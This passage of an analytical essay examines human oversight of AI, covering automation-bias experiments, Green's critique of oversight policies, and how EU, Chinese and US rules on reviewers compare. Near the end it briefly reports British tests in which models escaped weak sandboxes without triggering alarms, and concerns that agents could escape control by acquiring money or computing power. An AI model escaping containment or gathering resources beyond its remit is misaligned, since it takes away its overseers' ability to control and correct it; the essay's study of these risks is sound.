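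All the second readers could see the first reader's marks, whereas *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a design that keeps the readings separate. Two radiologists read each mammogram without the AI's result, and see it only in a consensus meeting about suspicious cases. Separate readings help only if the readers miss different things. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye images, similarly notes that settling disagreements can correct the AI's errors only if the human readers don't share them.

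The stadium could come closer to this by having the second guard compare the photographs without seeing the software's confidence score or her colleague's answer. Article 14(5) does not require either precaution.

### Deciding before seeing the output

A single overseer can also work more independently by recording her own judgment before seeing the software's result. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays, saw the AI's feedback and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points (9.6 for students) when it was wrong. People still abandoned correct answers after deciding first, but on those averages the feedback would have improved accuracy overall unless the AI was wrong in almost three-quarters of cases. The figures compare answers before and after feedback, so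 they don't show how much deciding first helped.

Buçinca and colleagues tested the order more directly in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave advice that was right three-quarters of the time. Some participants saw the advice with an explanation straight away. Others used "cognitive forcing" designs, which made them answer first, wait for the advice or ask for it.

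| Result | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing designs more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still found it far more often. Overall accuracy hardly changed because, as *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out, forcing designs also made people rely less on correct advice. An employer might still accept that trade-off if the software's errors fall mainly on one group of applicants. Participants also tended to do worse on the AI's errors with the designs they liked and trusted more, so a company that chooses its interface by user satisfaction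 may end up with one that makes those errors harder to correct.

*AI Watchdog* cites a study with 373 participants in which three cognitive forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 214 participants that tested questions about the plan an AI system proposes before it writes a text. Asking people to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding mental effort. Asking what would happen if a step changed worked less well, although interviewees found it more helpful. Asking both questions worked no better than asking only about assumptions.

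Chinese, EU and US rules rarely address whether reviewers should make their own judgment before seeing the AI's output. Article 14 of the EU AI Act would allow a provider of hiring software to hide the AI's score for an applicant until the recruiter has entered her own, but does not require it.

### Planted errors, workload and uncertain cases

Rare errors are harder to find than common ones, even for people who are looking for them. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people detect a smaller share of targets if 2% of the images contain one than if 50% do. When targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image, answer "nothing there" more readily, and raise fewer false alarms.

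The fictional weapons in airport X-ray images test screeners. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, they also make targets more frequent and give screeners feedback they would otherwise hardly ever get. If the ranking tool misjudged four of 400 applications and the employer added 20 fictitious ones with wrong scores, the recruiter would have 5% more to read, and the share of wrong scores would rise from 1% to nearly 6% (24 of 420). She would probably find more of the four real errors but also override more correct scores, so the employer should count both.

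The case for workload limits rests more on arithmetic than on experiments. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the evidence on time pressure as ambiguous and possibly dependent on the task. But reviewing 400 applications at 15 minutes each takes 100 hours, so an employer that allows a week forces the recruiter to skim most of them. In Anthropic's coding study, testers who had already answered 50 or more requests refused the dangerous command less often, which gives some support to limiting the number of decisions as well as the hours.

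Another way to save her attention is to send her only the cases in which the software is likely to be wrong. In the earlier lending example, a reviewer who read all 10,000 applications reduced the errors only from 800 to 756. Suppose she instead reads only the 2,000 least certain results, which contain 480 of the errors. If she again corrects 40% of the errors and wrongly changes 3% of the correct results, she removes 192 errors and adds about 46, leaving 654. She reads a fifth as many applications and leaves fewer errors, because she sees fewer correct results that she could wrongly change.

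Sending only uncertain answers to a person depends on the software flagging the answers most likely to be wrong. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes a way to check this. Experts grade some of the AI's answers by the standards they apply to their own work. The organisation uses the grades to set a rule for which answers it releases and which it sends to a person, so that the error rate among released answers stays under a chosen limit. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), people set the conditions under which an AI system may moderate content alone.

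The law may make this difficult. The other 8,000 applicants would receive decisions that no person had looked at, so Article 22 of the GDPR would apply, as would California's rules where they apply. A lender could avoid this by having someone look at every file, but it would then end up with more errors.

### Green's case against oversight policies

Green reviewed 41 policy documents on government algorithms and concluded that lawmakers should stop relying on human oversight as protection. He first argues that people can't do what the policies require. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to correct its predictions, even though judging a prediction can be harder than making one.

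His second argument is that having an overseer reassures the public and the courts, so agencies can adopt systems that would otherwise look unacceptable. This would matter even if overseers did somewhat better than he expects. His example is *Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin court accepted the risk score partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. But the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and the judge's freedom to ignore it is not enough to justify those changes.

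The overseer also takes the blame when the system is wrong. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong face-recognition match. The police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators. The chief said the technology had not failed, but had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated better, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to use the system.

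Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern the "moral crumple zone" in 2019. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, an operator with little control over an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure and protect the company that built it. The AI Act places its duties on providers and deployers, which limits how much legal blame falls on operators. It doesn't stop an employer from giving a recruiter ninety seconds per application and then disciplining her for a mistake.

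Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision. It would then have to show that people can oversee the algorithm and that decisions improve, through experiments first with lay people and then with staff like its own. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report, as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve surveillance technology. The agency would also have to keep monitoring how its staff use the algorithm.

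In 2021 Green found no policy that required such experiments before use. M-25-21 has since required federal agencies to test high-impact AI for its expected real-world results. This could include testing the staff, but the memo does not require it. Green wrote only about governments, and his proposal is realistic for a benefits agency that will make a million decisions with the same tool, but it would amount to a ban for an employer with one vacancy.

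### What the replies defend

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) argue in *Better together?* that oversight serves accountability and empathy as well as catching errors. Software can't be liable for a decision, but a person can answer for it. A teacher who learns that a failing student is caring for siblings can extend a deadline, which a fixed standard would not allow. Corrêa and colleagues find that the AI Act serves these aims only in part, noting that it has no rules on organisational oversight or on how long oversight should last.

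Melanie Fink, a legal scholar who wrote a 2026 commentary on Article 14, similarly thinks people are poor at double-checking an algorithm's accuracy but can give those affected the hearing to which they are entitled (reported in Leiden University's *Human in the loop*, 2026). This strongly supports oversight by a caseworker who meets the claimant, but not by a clerk who confirms scores and never speaks to an applicant. Like Green, Fink also warns against using oversight as an excuse to weaken other safeguards.

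The other reply is that oversight can be designed to be effective. Sarah Sterz and colleagues argued in 2024 that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, control over their own actions and the right intentions for the role. Fink groups the AI Act's requirements under authority, comprehension and environment. An organisation can improve most of these, and Langer and colleagues' experiments would show whether the changes had worked. Green himself says that how effective human oversight can become is an open empirical question. He would still object to systems that are unjust however accurate they become, because better oversight could make them easier to defend.

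For ordinary systems such as the ranking tool, the two sides mostly disagree about whether the system can be used before anyone has run the test. Green would keep it out of use until then. Under the AI Act, an employer will be able to rely on the tool in 2028 without ever having checked whether its own recruiter can spot a wrong score.

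## Whether the three jurisdictions are converging

An employer with offices in Lyon, Shanghai and Denver might hope to write one set of instructions for every recruiter who uses its ranking tool. It could do so if the three sets of rules were converging, but people who say that they are may be comparing different things:

- Governments may use the same words, such as "human oversight". Common clauses in international texts would show this.
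- The law may impose the same duties. A good test is whether one failing, such as leaving a recruiter untrained, would be illegal in all three cities.
- The rules may have the same purpose. Who can complain, and who is exempt, is better evidence of this than a preamble.
- Overseers may work in the same way. Proving that would take company procedures, review records and, ideally, detection rates.

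Governments can agree on words without changing any law, so common wording is weak evidence of anything else.

### Common words

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) comes close to the wording of the EU AI Act. Recommendations from the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, do not bind governments, but it expects those that adhere to them to do their best to follow them. Under the current text, organisations that operate AI should have safeguards "such as capacity for human agency and oversight". People should be able, as appropriate, to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm.

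The OECD did not list China among the adherents to its AI principles in December 2023. In 2019, China joined other G20 leaders in welcoming principles drawn from the OECD's, but those referred to a "capacity for human determination". The OECD added "human agency and oversight" and the clause on overriding in 2024. China has therefore endorsed the general idea through the G20, but not the two passages that most resemble Article 14.

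UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) goes further on decisions reserved for humans and on later review. If a decision is a matter of life and death or would be hard to reverse, "final human determination should apply". People should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights, and put their case to a named member of staff who can correct the decision. UNESCO also wants governments and companies to study how AI recommendations affect people's autonomy in making decisions, which would include automation bias.

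A UN General Assembly resolution of March 2024 is the best evidence of agreement among all three jurisdictions. The US proposed it, China co-sponsored it and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. It promotes human oversight, for example through review of automated decisions. The US has since become hostile to UN work on AI. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the US rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. The Assembly had just created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue first met in July 2026, according to *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026).

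The G7's Hiroshima code of 2023 adds little to convergence on human oversight because it has no clause on a person overseeing a system's decisions. It recommends that companies developing the most advanced systems test them, secure them and report incidents. Since February 2025 the OECD has collected companies' voluntary reports on how they follow the code.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, the only treaty in the group, obliges its parties to have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context and risks. Its explanatory report gives human review, before or after a decision, as one example of a safeguard. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and the list of parties showed only the EU's in October.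 The EU also declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act, so the employer in Lyon should not expect separate oversight duties.

Chinese texts more often use the word "control". The Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, included in documents that China (2025) sent to a UN commission, calls on developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The Shanghai Declaration of 2024 refers to "human decision-making and supervision" in a passage on using AI to prevent AI risks. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) uses neither phrase. It promotes "safety and controllability" without specifying whether the user, the company or the state should be in control.

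Another Chinese plan, from July 2026, covers "ethical oversight throughout the AI lifecycle", according to CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026). A yearly committee review could fit that description even if nobody monitored the system in operation. The plan also calls on countries to develop approaches suited to their own circumstances, so it does not aim for uniform rules.

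| Text | US | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD recommendation (non-binding) | Backs it as a member | Not an adherent in December 2023; welcomed the related G20 principles | Takes part in the OECD; 22 of its 27 states are members |
| UNESCO recommendation (voluntary) | Not a member in 2021; rejoined in 2023, but due to leave at the end of 2026 | Adopted it | Its member states adopted it |
| UN resolution of March 2024 (non-binding) | Proposed it | Co-sponsored it | Its member states supported it |
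| G7 Hiroshima code (voluntary) | Backs it | Outside the G7 | Backs it |
| Council of Europe convention (binding once in force) | Signed in 2024, not ratified | Not signed | Ratified in 2026 |
| China's 2025 action plan (non-binding) | Has not endorsed it | Promotes it | Has not endorsed it |

UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation* reports that all 193 member states adopted the UNESCO text. They did not include the US, which had left UNESCO in 2018. The UN resolution is the only text in the table that all three jurisdictions have formally supported, and one of its sponsors has largely lost interest in UN rules for AI.

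### Different duties

In the next table, "binding" includes law that does not apply yet, and Colorado law that the attorney general may not be able to enforce at first. The EU dates are for listed uses such as hiring.

| Duty | EU | China | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involvement threshold | Binding | Binding, though nobody has settled what "only" means | Binding in California |
| System designed for oversight | Binding from December 2027 | Binding for projects that need ethics review | Binding on federal agencies, in general terms; otherwise mostly absent |
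| Trained, competent overseer | Binding from December 2027 | Absent as a general duty | Binding on federal agencies |
| Override | Binding from December 2027 | Binding for reviewed projects, in general terms; soft for agents | Binding on federal agencies, in general terms; reviewers in California and Colorado need the power |
| Stop function | Binding from December 2027 | Binding for companion services; soft for AI in general | Federal agencies only, "when practicable"; absent for private developers |
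| Reserved decisions | Binding for platform workers' accounts | Binding for online prescriptions; soft for agents | Binding for some refusals of medical cover |
| Later review | Binding | Soft, with a binding right to refuse some decisions | Binding in California and Colorado from January 2027 |
| Minimum detection rate | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Each jurisdiction has a binding rule in the row on reserved decisions, but the rules cover different decisions, so they agree less than they appear to. For example, the Chinese rule on prescriptions does not help a courier in Shanghai, and a patient in Lyon gains nothing from the Californian rule on refusals of treatment.

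China's rules are weakest on overseers, even though its policy documents often mention human control. The rules cover projects, committees and products, but seldom the person overseeing the system. An employer that did not train its recruiters to oversee AI would break EU law from December 2027. It would probably not break any AI rule in Shanghai, and would break one in Denver only if those recruiters handled reviews.

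When a person reviews a decision after it is made, Colorado's statute requires more of that reviewer than the GDPR does, even though the EU is usually seen as the strictest regulator. The EU's right to human review covers more people, however.

The three agree completely only in setting no minimum detection rate.

### Rights, order and consumers

The best-known account of the three approaches, legal scholar Anu Bradford's *Digital Empires* (2023), describes the EU's as driven by rights, China's by the state and the US's by the market. People often divide oversight requirements in a similar way, saying that the EU's protect rights and safety, China's protect social order and state control, and the US's protect consumers and keep government agencies accountable.

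Some evidence points to differences between the three jurisdictions. China requires a second ethics review for models that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. The US memorandum M-25-21 makes agencies answer to the White House but gives the public no rights. The EU's rules on automated decisions let the person affected demand an explanation.

China's protections for platform workers do not fit neatly into this division. The rules do not contain the human override for delivery and ride-hailing algorithms that Geopolitechs describes. But the 2026 ethics measures direct reviewers to check for safeguards against "algorithmic exploitation", and the 2022 algorithm rules also protect couriers, so protecting workers is one of their purposes. A government may also protect couriers partly to avoid strikes, so a rule can serve both workers and social order.

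The EU's rules don't always put rights first. For example, they exempt police and border authorities from the two-person check on face recognition. The AI Act is also a market law, which lets a company sell the same product in 27 countries. Like China, the EU is concerned about AI's role in politics, and it lists systems meant to influence elections as high-risk, though its concern is the voter's free choice. In the US, M-25-21 defines high-impact AI by its effects on rights and safety, in terms similar to the EU's.

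AI companions allow a closer comparison because China, New York and California all regulated them within about a year. In an article comparing those rules, Xin finds that American law treats the software as a neutral tool and the user as someone who can choose rationally. Xin says this is why New York and California intervene only in extreme cases. Chinese law, in Xin's reading, treats the user as vulnerable and as part of a family and a society.

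The history of California's law complicates that explanation. Xin reports that the first version of the bill, from January 2025, would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding minors at unpredictable intervals, a technique that encourages compulsive use. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that there was too little evidence of addiction to justify government action, and the clause was dropped. A requirement for independent audits, which business and technology groups opposed, was also dropped. American courts have also protected computer code and platforms' editorial choices as speech, which makes it harder to regulate chatbot design.

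Some California lawmakers wanted to protect the same users from the same harm as the Chinese regulator. The final texts may differ as much because of lobbying and constitutional law as because of differing aims. China's regulator also weakened its draft, by dropping the human takeover requirement.

### Borrowing and shared standards

Legislators borrow from one another. Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law has much in common with Article 22 of the GDPR, which had applied for more than three years when the Chinese law took effect. Colorado's 2024 Act, like the EU's AI Act, had a category of high-risk systems and divided duties between developers and deployers. But Colorado has since repealed its Act, and Chinese courts may not interpret "only" in Article 24 as European courts interpret "solely" in Article 22.

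Jurisdictions can also arrive at similar rules without borrowing from one another. Xin notes that New York makes companion services remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a person. California requires a reminder every three hours for minors, and China's draft included one after two hours of continuous use. New York's law took effect in November 2025, a month before the Chinese draft came out. The regulators may have copied one another or all reacted to the same reports of users who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

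Technical standards are a more promising route to convergence, because engineers can follow the same document in countries whose governments disagree. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs supports the work of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, and China has adopted their standard for AI management systems as a recommended national standard. Montana's law on critical infrastructure lists an ISO/IEC standard among the frameworks a deployer can consider. All three jurisdictions could use ISO and IEC's guidance on human oversight if it is finished, but the EU is writing its own standard for Article 14.

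For AI agents, technical protocols may matter more than any of these documents. A protocol that lets one agent pass a task to another must also carry the user's permissions, so it affects when a person must approve an action. China's Opinions on AI agents promote a Chinese-backed protocol but also call for China to help write international standards. Geopolitechs reports that Huawei and Lenovo have joined a Linux Foundation group that works on such protocols, and warns that incompatible Chinese and American systems could split the market. If Chinese and American agents shared a permission format, recruiters in Shanghai and Denver might see the same approval request even if their laws differed.

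### One process for three offices

Bradford also argues that companies often follow EU rules worldwide, which she calls the "Brussels effect", because one version of a product costs less to run than several. This could happen with human review. Suppose the employer rejects 4,000 applicants a year in each of its three locations, and one in twenty asks for a review that takes half an hour. Reviewing every request would take 300 hours a year. Leaving out Shanghai, where only a recommended standard calls for manual review, would save 100 hours, but the employer would have to keep separate instructions and explain the difference to staff. A large company might well decide to offer the review everywhere.

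The software is harder to share. As an example of the cost of fragmented rules, the Chinese edition of the Fudan University study led by Yao Xu cites a forecast by the market-research firm IDC. IDC expects differences in national law to force about 70% of multinational companies to run separate AI systems in different regions by 2028. The forecast covers the technology, not the people who oversee it. But recruiters need training on the tool they use, so separate systems would require at least partly separate training.

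No published study appears to compare how one company's overseers work in all three jurisdictions, so claims that practice is converging or diverging are mostly guesses. Even identical procedures would be weak evidence of convergence, because reviewers following the same manual may have ninety seconds per file in one jurisdiction and fifteen minutes in another.

### What Chinese and Western writers conclude

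Those who see convergence tend to compare lists of principles. Geopolitechs says China's criteria for ethics review, which include fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy, broadly align with the OECD principles and the EU AI Act. It adds that China puts more weight on controllability and preventing risk when it applies them. The newsletter also compares the user's final say over an agent with European discussions of "meaningful human control". Yao sees governments converging on method, as they regulate particular uses of AI, step in earlier in development and rely more on scientific testing.

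Yao nevertheless expects great-power rivalry over chips, data and technical standards to fragment the rules. The Chinese edition also expects fragmentation because countries interpret and rank principles such as "people-centred" AI differently, which causes substantive conflict when they write and apply ethical standards. It advises governments to stop expecting a single demanding framework soon and to agree first on limits for the most dangerous uses. It also recommends that a person keep the final power to intervene in systems that inform strategic decisions.

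The Fudan researchers also write that people officially "in the loop" or "on the loop" of military systems often do little more than give formal approval. Green made much the same criticism of human oversight of American government algorithms. Chinese and Western researchers may therefore agree more about how oversight fails than their governments do about what to require.

The three jurisdictions agree less about how much oversight AI agents will need. According to Geopolitechs, many American experts worry that agents could escape human control by acquiring money or computing power. Many Chinese experts consider this unrealistic, because people can cap an agent's computing power, credit and permissions, or switch it off. These limits are sensible, but the British tests in which models escaped weak sandboxes without setting off an alarm show that they can fail in practice. If Chinese regulators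 trust such limits more than regulators in the US or EU do, they have less reason to require a skilled person to watch the agent.

Those who see convergence and those who don't are partly addressing different questions. A Chinese committee and a European regulator can both ask whether users are able to intervene, which supports the case for convergence. But they may accept very different answers, and no court or regulator has published enough decisions to show how much the accepted answers differ.

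### The direction of change

Between April and July 2026, all three jurisdictions delayed or loosened a duty. China dropped its human takeover requirement, Colorado narrowed its AI law in the US, and the EU postponed its high-risk requirements. Yao sees a general shift in AI policy towards development, and the Chinese edition adds that both China and the US prefer not to legislate too early, to leave room for innovation.

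That may explain the common direction, but the changes did not bring the rules much closer together. The EU kept its oversight requirements and changed only the date they take effect. Colorado dropped duties on risk management but kept human review. China removed an emergency duty for one kind of product. If the EU had also dropped Article 14, the three would have become more alike because they all required less.

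Other duties grew during the same period. China's Opinions on AI agents, though only soft law, give users a final say that earlier Chinese rules on AI did not spell out. In the EU, new rights to a review for borrowers and platform workers were due to apply by early December 2026, and California and Colorado follow in January. The clearest convergence of duties so far is mainly between the EU and these two states, which are giving more people a way to have someone review a decision that went against them. China's newest policy instead strengthens the position of the agent's user, who in hiring is the recruiter, not the applicant.

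The gap in the oversight required before a decision will probably widen. If the EU keeps to its December 2027 start date, an employer in Lyon will have a legal duty to support the recruiters who oversee its AI systems, and nothing now planned would place the same duty on an employer in Shanghai.
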